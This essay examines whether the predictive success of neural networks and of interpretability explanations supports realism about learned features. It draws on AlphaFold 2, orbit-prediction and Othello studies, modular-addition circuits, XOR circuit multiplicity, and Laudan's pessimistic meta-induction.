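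The philosophers' main example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In the 2020 competition, its median error for the backbone of a protein was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. The system first compares a protein's amino acid sequence with related sequences and known structures to estimate which parts of the protein lie close together. It then turns this estimate into positions in space and refines them repeatedly. We should expect AlphaFold 2 to succeed if it represents protein shapes accurately, whereas its success would be very surprising if it systematically misrepresented them, for instance by violating basic geometry.

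One might object that training already explains the success, since DeepMind adjusted the system until its predictions were good. This explains how DeepMind came to have a successful system, but it doesn't explain what makes the system succeed now. If a copy of AlphaFold 2 appeared on a server by pure chance, with no history of training, it would predict equally well and we could still ask why. (Van Fraassen offered a similar explanation for the success of science, on which unsuccessful theories simply don't survive, and realists give a similar reply.)

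However, AlphaFold 2 is a favourable case for the argument, because its designers built in some of what scientists already knew, including the fact that related proteins fold in similar ways and a geometric constraint that every physical structure obeys. Some of the match between the system and the world therefore came from people, so the example tells us less about what training produces by itself. We also can't learn from the argument how the system represents proteins. When the philosophers wrote, researchers understood the architecture well but could not translate the learned weights into principles a person could follow.

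The philosophers claim only that their argument is as good as the no-miracles argument for science, not that either is sound. They recognise that an anti-realist who finds it absurd to infer accurate representations from AlphaFold 2's success could take this as a reason to reject the no-miracles argument too.

### Quasi-representations

In the abstract of a later talk, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, the group announces two doubts about whether the first version was as plausible as the traditional argument. The replacement appears in *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), which argues that predictive success supports the existence of *quasi-representations*, things inside a system that would count as representations if they were about something.

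GraphCast is an AI system that forecasts weather around the world. Suppose that one pattern of activity in GraphCast rises and falls with the air pressure over Iceland, and that later layers use the pattern as they would if it stood for that pressure. The pattern could then be a quasi-representation whether or not it is about air pressure or anything else.

This version is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on any theory of content, and *Explaining AI's successes* presents it as compatible with both anti-realism and selective realism, the view that we should believe only some parts of a successful theory. But it gives up reference, because it doesn't require anything in GraphCast to be about anything, including air pressure. Of the four claims about a feature, the argument could support at most the first, that the network computes with it. The conclusion may also be trivial, since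 structural correspondences are so easy to find. *Explaining AI's successes* defends the argument against this charge, and any such defence has to specify which correspondences count without relying on what the patterns are about.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a much stronger connection between predictive success and the world. They compare features to subatomic particles, which researchers also posit to explain what they can see. In their view, training data inherits structure from the world, and networks generalise to the extent that they learn or approximate this structure. They describe a representation as a pattern of activations that corresponds to features of the input data "(and hence the external world)". If they are right, good performance on new data is evidence that patterns inside the network correspond to things outside it, which is close to Putnam's conclusion about reference.

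The step from the data to the world needs more support than the word "hence". Text reflects its writers' habits as well as the world. A network could also predict well from regularities that hold in its data but have little to do with how the world works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks rely on memorised answers or faulty heuristics. For the no-miracles argument to work, we need some idea of how often *successful* networks do this.

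### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Realists about science usually can't test whether a theory that fits the observations is also true, because they have no independent access to the hidden parts of the world. Researchers can sometimes run a test like this on a neural network, because they can train it on a simulated world whose laws they chose. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this with simulated planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*

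They used Newton's laws to simulate planets orbiting suns, and trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to predict the positions. It had 109 million parameters and learned from ten million sequences, each describing a different solar system. On solar systems that it had not seen, its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean that they accounted for all of the variation. Johannes Kepler could also predict the positions of planets very well, using the geometry of their orbits. Isaac Newton went further and explained the orbits by a force between the sun and each planet, which depends on their masses and the distance between them:

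$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics. They looked at how it adapts to new tasks rather than searching its activations for a force, reasoning that a scientist who understands mechanics can apply it to a new problem with only a little data. First they made 100 small datasets whose correct answers were simple functions of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They retrained the network on each dataset and compared its answers on new inputs with those of an "oracle", a model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

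They then retrained the network to predict the force itself. Its predictions for our own solar system were poor after training on 1% of the true forces. They also retrained it on 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by its predictions. The search returned a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five left out distance. When they applied the same search to the oracle's predictions, it returned Newton's law every time.

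A network can predict orbits almost perfectly and still not generalise as Newtonian mechanics would. How much this weakens the realist's case depends on what the internals have to match. If the network's target is the positions of the planets, it may well represent its target accurately, and it isn't a counterexample. If the target includes masses and forces, the network succeeds without a match, which gives us a reason to raise our estimate of $P(S\mid \neg T)$, though one case can't tell us by how much. The 2024 argument was about "task-related" targets, and predicting positions was the only task in the original training. Limiting the target to positions protects the argument, but then success is no evidence that the network has captured forces, which are the sort of unobservable thing that realists wanted the argument to establish.

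Another reply is that the experiment tests how the network behaves after retraining, not what was inside it beforehand, and retraining may fail to use something that is there. The comparison with the oracle also seems a little unfair, because the oracle received the planets' masses while the network had to infer them from positions. A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, so the force on it can't be calculated from its path alone. This might explain some of the strange laws, but it is a weaker explanation for the poor predictions for our own solar system, where the masses never change and the researchers supplied some of the true forces.

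Vafa and colleagues also cite a network that did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data. Its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it, so, as with AlphaFold 2, part of the match between the network's internals and the world came from its designers.

The study also complicates the evidence from Othello-GPT. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on Othello games, and each network's top choice was a legal move about 90% of the time. They then retrained the networks on small tasks whose answers depended only on the board, so two lists of moves leading to the same board should have received the same answer. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), the transformer scored 0.70, no better than a transformer that had not been trained on games (0.71). Training on games helped the other four types, which scored between 0.56 and 0.68. When the researchers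 retrained a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. It had apparently recovered little more of the board than it needed to find a legal move.

This is compatible with the earlier success of probes. If the activations contain several descriptions of the game, a probe doesn't show which of them the network relies on when it learns something new.

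### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared the internals of two networks that succeed equally well. (This is not the Kumar who studied probes.) Each network is very small and draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture, which is a complete record of what the network does. Researchers can also plot each neuron's activity at every pixel to see how the network builds the picture.

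One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. An evolutionary algorithm changed the weights and wiring of the networks that drew the pictures. Kumar and colleagues took a layered version of the skull network, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it to draw the same skull by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. The retrained network's picture is effectively identical to the original network's.

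The evolved and trained networks differ internally. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the shape of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. It needs only 24 distinct patterns of activity. The trained network has far more patterns than it needs, and it doesn't seem to encode the two sides as symmetric until the output layer, after twelve layers of what looks like patchwork. Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights in each network. In the evolved network this could change the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the trained network it produced meaningless distortions that almost always broke the symmetry. The researchers chose which of these examples to print, but they say the examples are broadly representative, and they released the full set.

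*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* calls the trained network's internal representation "fractured" and "entangled". It is fractured because information that belongs together, such as the shape shared by the two sides of the skull in the image it generates, is split into disconnected pieces. It is entangled because pieces that should be independent interfere with each other.

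Kumar and colleagues found similar disorder when they looked at activations along a different set of directions instead of individual neurons, and when they varied the weights in ways that didn't depend on any choice of directions. These checks matter because, according to the superposition hypothesis, features correspond to directions rather than individual neurons. A tidy set of features that these methods missed might still exist, but the results make this seem less likely.

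A better reply for the realist is that the trained network never predicted anything, because it received the correct colour of every pixel during training. Realists usually count only the prediction of novel phenomena as success, and with good reason, since a clerk can copy out a table of eclipses without mistakes and not understand astronomy. It is also unclear whether the network represents anything *inaccurately*. It lacks the generalisation that the skull is roughly symmetric, but it gets each side of the skull right.

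Kumar and colleagues present the skull as an analogy for larger networks and acknowledge that it comes from a toy domain. Their evidence about language models is weaker. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but it got the total wrong every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This suggests that GPT-3 had no single procedure for addition. But because GPT-3 failed on the second sum, the example doesn't show that a network can succeed without internals that match the world. Kumar and colleagues add that such failures become harder to find in larger models. The internals may have improved, or the same disorder may now cause fewer visible mistakes.

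*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes how two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still differ under intervention, when somebody changes part of the system. This may help the realist, who could adopt a stricter standard and count a network as successful only if it continues to do well after changes that the training data did not cover. The trained skull network fails this standard, so it has no success for accurate internals to explain. But the orbit network fails it too, since it did badly as soon as the task changed. A realist who sets the skull aside for this reason can't also object that the orbit study only tested how a network adapts. A stricter standard should lower $P(S\mid \neg T)$, which helps the argument, but it also lowers the proportion of networks that succeed at all, and nobody seems to have measured either number.

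## Does a successful interpretation show that the features are really there?

The no-miracles argument can also start from the success of a researcher's interpretation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first use it to infer from a network's good predictions that its internals match the world. They then apply it to a researcher whose explanation of the network correctly predicts the activations at each layer. It would be a miracle, they argue, if this explanation were badly wrong about how the network computes its answers.

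A realist about particular features needs both steps, because even if a network is accurate, researchers might have divided its activations into the wrong units or misunderstood what those units do.

### Matching the steps as well as the answer

Two people can both work out that 12 × 15 is 180, one by adding 120 and 60, the other by changing the problem to 6 × 30. If we explain the second person's answer by saying that they added 120 and 60, we get the answer right and the reasoning wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement about outputs *behavioural faithfulness*. *Explanatory faithfulness* also requires agreement about the steps in between. Suppose an explanation implies that the activations at layer *i* should be $\mathbf{s}_i$, while the network's actual activations are $\mathbf{x}_i$. The explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that

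$$\mathbf{s}_i \approx \mathbf{x}_i \quad\text{at every layer } i$$

for the inputs it covers.

Their target is what they call the network's *ur-explanation*, an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. Researchers can't check an explanation against the ur-explanation directly, so they need indirect evidence. The argument has two premises: the explanation is highly successful at predicting the relevant information in each layer's activations, and the activations pass Harding's three tests for representation. If both hold, we have reason to believe that the explanation approximately corresponds to the ur-explanation.

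The answer depends largely on what counts as relevant and how close a match has to be. A complete record of the network's calculations would match the activations exactly, but nobody would learn much from it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, and want explanations to be compact as well as faithful. A compact explanation leaves things out, so someone has to decide how much error to allow and how to measure it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right choice depends on what the explanation is for.

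They also caution in a footnote that the tests researchers run in practice may provide evidence of explanatory faithfulness that is much too weak. Some interpretability explanations do worse than others layer by layer, and replacing part of the network with them noticeably changes its performance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of an explanation that does well concerns a small network that learned modular addition.

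### A network that adds on a circle

Modular addition is the arithmetic of clocks. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because we add 10 and 3 and subtract 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this with 113 in place of 12. It received two numbers *a* and *b*, each from 0 to 112, and had to output the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The researchers trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon memorised these, but began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

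They claim that the finished network works as follows.

1. It places each number on a circle. The number *a* becomes a point with coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$.
2. It combines the two points into a point whose angle is the sum of their angles, using the identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score proportional to $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when *c* is correct.

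The network does this on five circles at once. On each circle $w = 2\pi k/113$, where *k* is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle, and the five values of *k* are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One circle would leave very little room for error. With *k* = 14, the right answer scores 1 and the answer eight places above it scores 0.998. If we add the scores from all five circles with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the other answer about 1.4.

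This explanation makes predictions about every stage of the network. The representations of the input numbers should consist of waves at a few frequencies, and only six frequencies are significant, of which the later stages appear to use five. The neurons should contain the sine and cosine of the summed angle, and these functions account for between 93% and 98% of the variance along the ten directions that the output stage reads. The final scores should be a weighted sum of five cosines, and such a sum accounts for 95% of their variance. The researchers fitted only five weights to about 1.4 million scores (one for each combination of *a*, *b* and *c*), so it would be surprising to get this result by chance.

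Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the network and measured its loss, where lower is better. Guessing at random among the 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the neuron activity for the sine and cosine of the summed angle | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
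| Keep only the five key frequencies in the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions that the output stage reads | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

The network therefore needs the parts the explanation mentions and does slightly better without much of the rest. The improvement means the explanation doesn't match everything in the network. The other 79 neurons fit the formulas less well, and something in the leftover activity interferes a little with the answers. But the original loss was already so small that this hardly matters in practice.

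The explanation also had a novel success of the kind realists look for. The researchers identified the five frequencies in the finished network, then measured them in earlier versions. They found that the network had gradually come to rely on these frequencies well before its accuracy on new pairs rose. The seemingly sudden improvement came in the last stage of this gradual change, when the network shed its memorised answers.

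These results meet the first two of Harding's tests quite well, since the summed angle is present in the activations and the network uses it. Testing for misrepresentation would require a further experiment, such as rotating the internal angle to that of a different sum and checking whether the answer changes to match. Even so, this is about as good as evidence for an interpretation gets, and the results are unlikely to be a coincidence. It is harder to extend the conclusion to other networks. Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more circuits on much harder tasks.

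### The same sum by another method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 instead of 113. A standard one-layer transformer learned the algorithm described above, which they call the Clock. When they kept the transformer from varying its attention (the mechanism that sets how much each token contributes), it learned a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza. Both networks place numbers on circles and add correctly.

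The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, 6 and 7 are next to each other, so their midpoint is near the edge. The numbers 10 and 3 are nearly opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre. Both pairs add up to 1 o'clock, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. In general, the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line, so a network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. The Clock has to multiply coordinates to add the angles, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to build out of ReLUs.

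The algorithms differ in how strongly they favour the right answer:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, so a Pizza network should be more confident about 6 + 7 than about 10 + 3. A Clock network should be equally confident about both. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network without variable attention, its confidence depended on the difference between the numbers, as the Pizza formula implies. The formula accounted for over 99% of the variance in the network's scores.

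The Clock formula accounted for about 75%. This is high for the wrong algorithm because the two formulas share the factor that picks out the right answer. Any explanation on which the network adds correctly will partly fit for that reason, whatever it implies about the steps in between. A researcher who found circles in this network and tried the Clock formula without knowing about the Pizza might well have been satisfied with 75%.

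The Clock and the Pizza don't cover most of the networks. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, and only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had circular representations by their criterion. The shares were about 10%, 12% and 6% for those with two, three and four layers. The other networks arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the algorithms these networks use for later study. Some of the circular networks may combine the Clock and the Pizza. The Pizza network also had three other circles that were easy to see in its representations but played little part in its answers, so a network doesn't always use the clear patterns found in it.

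None of this refutes the second use of the no-miracles argument, which concerns one network at a time. It even gives the realist some support, because the researchers could tell which of the two algorithms a given network used. But the findings show that neither correct answers nor a familiar-looking representation is enough to identify the algorithm. The different methods can also look alike when described more abstractly, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm behind them.

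A recent result on multiplication shows how much an interpretation can depend on the researcher's choice of description. Networks can learn modular multiplication too, but earlier analyses found waves of every frequency in them and no simple algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the complexity came from the method of analysis. If we divide by a prime number such as 7, every remainder except zero is the remainder of a power of one fixed number, so we can multiply two remainders by adding their exponents. For example, 2 and 6 are the remainders of 3² and 3³, so their product has the same remainder as 3⁵, which is 5. When the analysis uses waves over the exponents instead of the numbers themselves, the representation becomes sparse and shows that the network multiplies by adding exponents.

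Both sets of waves describe the same activations, but the waves over exponents give a much shorter description. A realist will naturally conclude that the shorter description captures the network's algorithm. This conclusion seems plausible here, but it relies on simplicity as a guide to truth as well as on the match with the activations.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim that a network's ur-explanation is unique. If so, two explanations that disagree about the steps can't both be faithful, and a good enough test should eliminate one of them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checked whether current tests do this, using networks small enough for a computer to search through the possible explanations.

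Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that do the task on their own, and found 85 that did it perfectly. They then tried to interpret every neuron in a circuit as a logic gate such as AND or OR. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations, for a total of more than 45,000.

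Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for places where the network might implement it. They tested each candidate causally, by replacing an activation with the value it has on another input and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm implies. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways of locating them in the network that passed every such test, including some for each algorithm.

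One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activity is 0 when both inputs are off, 0.4 when one is on and 0.9 when both are on. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any activity above 0.2 as "on", and an AND gate if we set the threshold at 0.6. The number of such choices grows quickly with the number of neurons.

Realists have some good replies. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a network could hold the same information in two places. A circuit that can do the task alone also may not be the one that does it in the intact network, just as a ship's spare engine could drive the ship but normally doesn't. And explanatory faithfulness requires an interpretation to match the activations themselves, whereas a logic gate only has to sort them into two groups. The neuron with activities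 of 0, 0.4 and 0.9 is more active when more of its inputs are on, and AND and OR are both rough descriptions of that pattern.

This last reply weakens the claim of uniqueness, though. There is exactly one complete record of what the network does, and no researcher would call it an explanation. Once we simplify the record, there may be several equally good ways to do it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could say that the best explanation is unique for a given level of precision, but Méloux and colleagues deliberately held the purpose of the explanation and the method of simplifying fixed, and still found many. They considered choosing the explanation with the fewest parts, and report that simplicity did not single one out in their experiments either. (Williams and colleagues doubt that we should expect a single correct way to divide up a network at all.)

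A better reply is that XOR is too easy a test. It has only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of added noise, so an explanation has few chances to fail. The modular addition network has 12,769 possible inputs, and Nanda and colleagues predicted the form of its activations as well as its answers. Some of Méloux and colleagues' results support this reply. When they trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell, although it did not fall noticeably further beyond four gates.

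As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. This result concerns only which parts can produce the right output, so it is weaker evidence than the XOR results about whether explanations are faithful. The researchers recognise that large language models may be different, but think someone would have to show why the problem disappears at that scale, and this seems right.

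The argument from miracles works only if wrong explanations rarely succeed. This is plausible for the modular addition network. But if the 45,000 interpretations of the XOR network really conflict, at most a few could be right, so nearly all the explanations that pass the test are wrong.

### How strong are the tests?

Statistical tests can improve on informal judgements of fit. In 2024, Shi and colleagues proposed using formal significance tests to evaluate hypotheses about circuits in language models, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi think their argument supports this approach. On their view, a circuit that passes at a suitable significance level is probably explanatorily faithful, not just behaviourally faithful. Someone who treats networks as black boxes could accept the same result but take it to describe only the statistics of the network's behaviour.

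Significance tests don't solve the earlier problem about base rates. If few of the candidate circuits are faithful, most of those that pass could still be unfaithful. A stricter threshold would help if the unfaithful circuits sometimes scored worse than the faithful ones. But the 85 circuits for XOR all matched the network perfectly on the test data, so no threshold on that measure could separate them. Researchers would need a different kind of test, like the one Zhong and colleagues devised after noticing that the Clock and the Pizza should differ in confidence.

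Figures for how much of a network an explanation recovers need similar care. The 95% for the modular addition network is impressive partly because the same explanation also predicted what happened when researchers removed components. Without such evidence, a somewhat lower figure could come from an explanation that describes the wrong algorithm, as the Clock formula's 75% did. The figure of at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries isn't directly comparable, since it measures activations at one layer rather than final scores, but it gives little reason to think the dictionaries' features are the units the model computes with.

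### Putting the two steps together

Suppose there is a 0.75 probability (the figure from the earlier worked example) that a network's internals match the world, and the same probability that a researcher's interpretation matches those internals. If the two are independent, the probability that both hold is

$$0.75 \times 0.75 \approx 0.56$$

These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has estimated the real ones. The two steps may also not be independent, and without that assumption the probability that both hold could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75. It would be near the top if networks that match the world are also easier for people to interpret, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi's optimism about human understanding might suggest. Researchers could also make the steps look more closely connected than they are by reading their own picture of the world into a network.

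This discount does not apply to the narrower claim that Claude 3 Sonnet computes with feature 34M/31164353, because that claim requires only that the interpretation match the network.

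## Does the history of successful but false theories count against learned features?

The no-miracles argument works only if wrong theories rarely succeed, whether we treat the network or the researcher's interpretation as the theory. The usual reason to doubt this is that the history of science contains many theories that worked well for a time but that nobody believes now.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces this doubt about scientific theories to Paris in the 1890s, where Ferdinand Brunetière, Leo Tolstoy and others pointed out how quickly theories come and go, and concluded that science could at best predict things. In 1978, Putnam worried that if no term in the science of fifty years earlier referred to anything, then by a "meta-induction" no term in current science does either, except perhaps terms for what we can observe. Philosophers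 now call this argument the *pessimistic meta-induction*.

### Laudan's list

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, gave the argument its best-known form. He counts a theory as successful if it has explained things in a variety of contexts, led to confirmed predictions and had broad scope. He deliberately keeps this standard fairly low because realists want to explain why science in general works. By a much stricter standard, most of science would be unsuccessful, and realists would have little to explain.

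He then lists twelve theories that met this standard although, as far as we can tell now, some of their central terms referred to nothing. These theories posited such things as the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medicine, the vital forces of physiology, phlogiston (a substance chemists thought burning things gave off), caloric (a fluid they identified with heat), and two ethers, one for light and one for electromagnetism. Laudan says the list could go on and on, and he guesses that for every highly successful past theory whose terms referred, one could find half a dozen whose terms did not.

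Laudan accepts that a theory can't be approximately true if its central terms refer to nothing. But he thinks a theory can refer to real things, succeed and still be badly wrong. Between about 1920 and 1960, geologists had a successful account of the earth's structure, which denied that continents move sideways. The continents were real, but the geologists were wrong about the basic mechanisms. A theory can also refer to real things and fail, as atomic theory did in the eighteenth century, when it explained so little that most chemists gave it up.

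Caloric and the optical ether matter most because they are the hardest to dismiss as bad science. Augustin Fresnel's theory treated light as waves in an ether, and it implied that the shadow of a circular disc should have a bright spot at its centre. This seemed absurd, but experimenters found the spot. Laudan says this counts as success if anything does. He adds that James Clerk Maxwell considered the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. Lavoisier, Laplace and others used caloric to explain how heat travels and what it does in chemical reactions. Laplace also used it to correct Newton's calculation of the speed of sound, which was too low because Newton ignored the heating of air when a sound wave compresses it.

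Some realists reply that they meant to defend only *mature* sciences. This may exclude the humours, but Putnam himself said that physics is mature if any science is, and the ethers belong to nineteenth-century physics.

### An induction or a set of counterexamples?

The list can be used in at least two ways. It can support an induction: most successful theories in the past were false, so most successful theories today probably are too. It can also provide counterexamples to the realist's claim that success is a reliable sign of truth. Mizrahi (2013), in *The pessimistic induction*, separates these two readings and a third, on which the argument is a deductive *reductio*, and argues that all three fail.

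The induction needs a fair sample of past theories, and Laudan chose his cases to make a point. Someone else could choose different cases, such as the theory of atoms. Around 1900, some physicists cited how quickly past theories had been abandoned as a reason not to take atoms seriously. Within about a decade, Albert Einstein and Jean Perrin's work on Brownian motion had persuaded most of the doubters that atoms exist.

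Counterexamples don't have to be a fair sample, but they also prove less. Realists say that success *usually* goes with truth, and twelve exceptions are compatible with this if there are enough cases on the other side. What matters is how often false theories succeed. If Laudan's list persuades us to raise this number from 0.1 to Sprenger's 0.25, the chance that a successful theory is approximately true falls from 0.75 to 0.23, as we saw earlier. The working shows why it falls so far (true theories still succeed 90% of the time, and 30% of all theories succeed):

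$$P(T) = \frac{0.3-0.25}{0.9-0.25} \approx 0.077 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(T\mid S) \approx \frac{0.9\times 0.077}{0.3} \approx 0.23$$

The change lowers the final probability both because false theories now produce more of the successes and because we have to lower our estimate of the share of theories that were true to begin with, from 0.25 to about 0.08. If we had an independent reason to keep that estimate at 0.25, the final probability would be about 0.55.

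Laudan guessed that for every successful theory that refers, half a dozen do not. If only one in seven refers, then at most one in seven (about 0.14) is approximately true. With the same values for the other quantities, false theories would have to succeed at least 27% of the time. This is close to Sprenger's figure, though neither number is a measurement.

### Is the induction a statistical mistake?

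Lewis (2001) argues in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy* that realists don't need to dispute Laudan's history, because his conclusion doesn't follow from it. The problem is again base rates. Suppose that in an early period only 20 of 1,000 theories are approximately true. If true theories succeed 90% of the time and false ones 10% of the time, 18 of the successful theories will be true and 98 will be false. Success is still good evidence, because it raises the probability that a theory is true from 2% to about 16%. But a historian who looked only at the successful theories would find more than five false ones for every true one, and might conclude that success is no evidence of truth. In a later period when half of all theories were true, a successful theory would have a 90% chance of being true.

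To find out how often false theories succeed, we would therefore have to count the false theories that failed, and no list of successes includes them. This seems right, so Laudan's ratio of half a dozen to one, even if accurate, can't settle the value of $P(S\mid\neg T)$ without further assumptions. (The calculation above assumed that 30% of theories succeed, which is not true of Lewis-style cases like this one.) But the realist still needs a reason to think that the share of true theories has gone up. A natural reason is that the share of *successful* theories has gone up, as it would if science found more truths and the success rates of true and false theories stayed the same.

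An empiricist can explain the same improvement differently. Dieks, in *The Probabilistic No-Miracle Argument*, points out that successful theories aren't random guesses. They come from a method, *M*, which an empiricist can credit with producing theories that work whether or not they are true. In that case

$$P(S\mid T,M) = P(S\mid \neg T,M) \quad\text{and so}\quad P(T\mid S,M) = P(T\mid M)$$

and success adds nothing to the probability that a theory is true. Realists will deny the first equation, so this doesn't refute them, but it does show how much they are assuming when they say that a false theory could succeed only by luck.

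Marc Lange made a related complaint about the induction, that a few fields with high turnover can account for most of the false theories in the record. Suppose one field has replaced its theory forty times while nine others have kept their first. Most of the theories ever held would then be false, although nine of the ten current ones might be true. Saatsi (2005), in *Pessimistic induction and two fallacies*, defends the argument against both Lewis and Lange by appealing to its original purpose, and thinks realists should return to disputing its premises. If Laudan's aim is only to undermine the realist's explanation of success, he doesn't have to show that current theories are probably false. I think this is the fairer way to read him.

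### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford makes a different historical argument, about scientists rather than theories, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as his "new induction". Scientists often accept a theory because it does better than every rival they can think of, but they have repeatedly failed to think of rivals that fitted the evidence equally well and that later scientists accepted. Stanford's main cases are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Darwin proposed that the parts of the body throw off particles that collect in the reproductive organs. He apparently never considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. If such *unconceived alternatives* were common then, they are probably common now.

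Realists can reply that many more scientists work today and that they search more thoroughly for alternatives. Dieks doubts that this helps much, since people may fail to find alternatives because the problem is hard, human abilities are limited, or a field is conservative.

This argument applies directly to interpretability, since the first interpreters of Othello-GPT did not try the alternatives "mine" and "yours". It applies less clearly to the networks themselves. Votsis, in *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations*, notes that scientists have tended to try simple relations, such as linear and inverse-square ones, whereas networks can build extremely complicated ones. A network is therefore not restricted to hypotheses that a person could state. But training can also miss simple relations that people have found. The network that predicted orbits, for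 example, showed no sign of the inverse-square law.

### Counting only novel predictions

Realists most often reply to Laudan by raising the standard for success. If a theory has to predict something it was not built to fit, most of his examples look much weaker. The theories of crystalline spheres and humours mainly fit what astronomers and physicians already believed.

The ether theory passes this test because it predicted the bright spot. Caloric is a borderline case because people had measured the speed of sound long before Laplace's correction, but nobody had designed caloric to give the right value. The list may grow again, because *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (Vickers 2013) presents new historical cases against realism. Laudan would also object that a stricter standard leaves much of science's success unexplained. This is a fair objection to Putnam, but a realist who aims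 to explain less can accept it.

So the reply only partly solves the problem. It probably lowers $P(S\mid\neg T)$, but it leaves too few cases to estimate that probability with much confidence.

### What did "ether" refer to?

Another reply is that some of the terms on the list did refer. On the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke suggested and Putnam extended to scientific terms, a term like "electricity" refers to whatever causes the effects that led people to introduce it, even if they described that cause badly. Hardin and Rosenberg, in *In defense of convergent realism* (1982), argued along these lines that "ether" could have referred to the electromagnetic field, which now plays the role physicists gave the ether.

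Laudan answered two years later that this makes reference too easy. Aristotle explained falling by natural places, Descartes by vortices, Newton by a force and Einstein by the curvature of space-time. They were working on the same problem, but it would be odd to say they were all talking about the same thing. If playing the same explanatory role were enough for reference, hardly any term would fail to refer, and a realist who said our terms refer would be claiming very little.

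Stathis Psillos tried to find a middle position with his *causal-descriptive* account, on which a term refers to whatever causes the phenomena through certain core properties that scientists ascribed to it. The ether's core properties were that it carried light at a finite speed and held the light's energy on the way. The electromagnetic field does both, so on this account "ether" referred to it. "Phlogiston" referred to nothing, because nothing has the core properties ascribed to phlogiston.

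This is better, but it requires deciding which properties belong to the core. Laudan had already pointed out that ether theorists made claims about the ether's density, fine structure and compressibility, none of which survive in modern physics. Many of them would have denied that something without mechanical properties could be a medium. We can easily leave those properties out of the core now because we know the claims about them were wrong.

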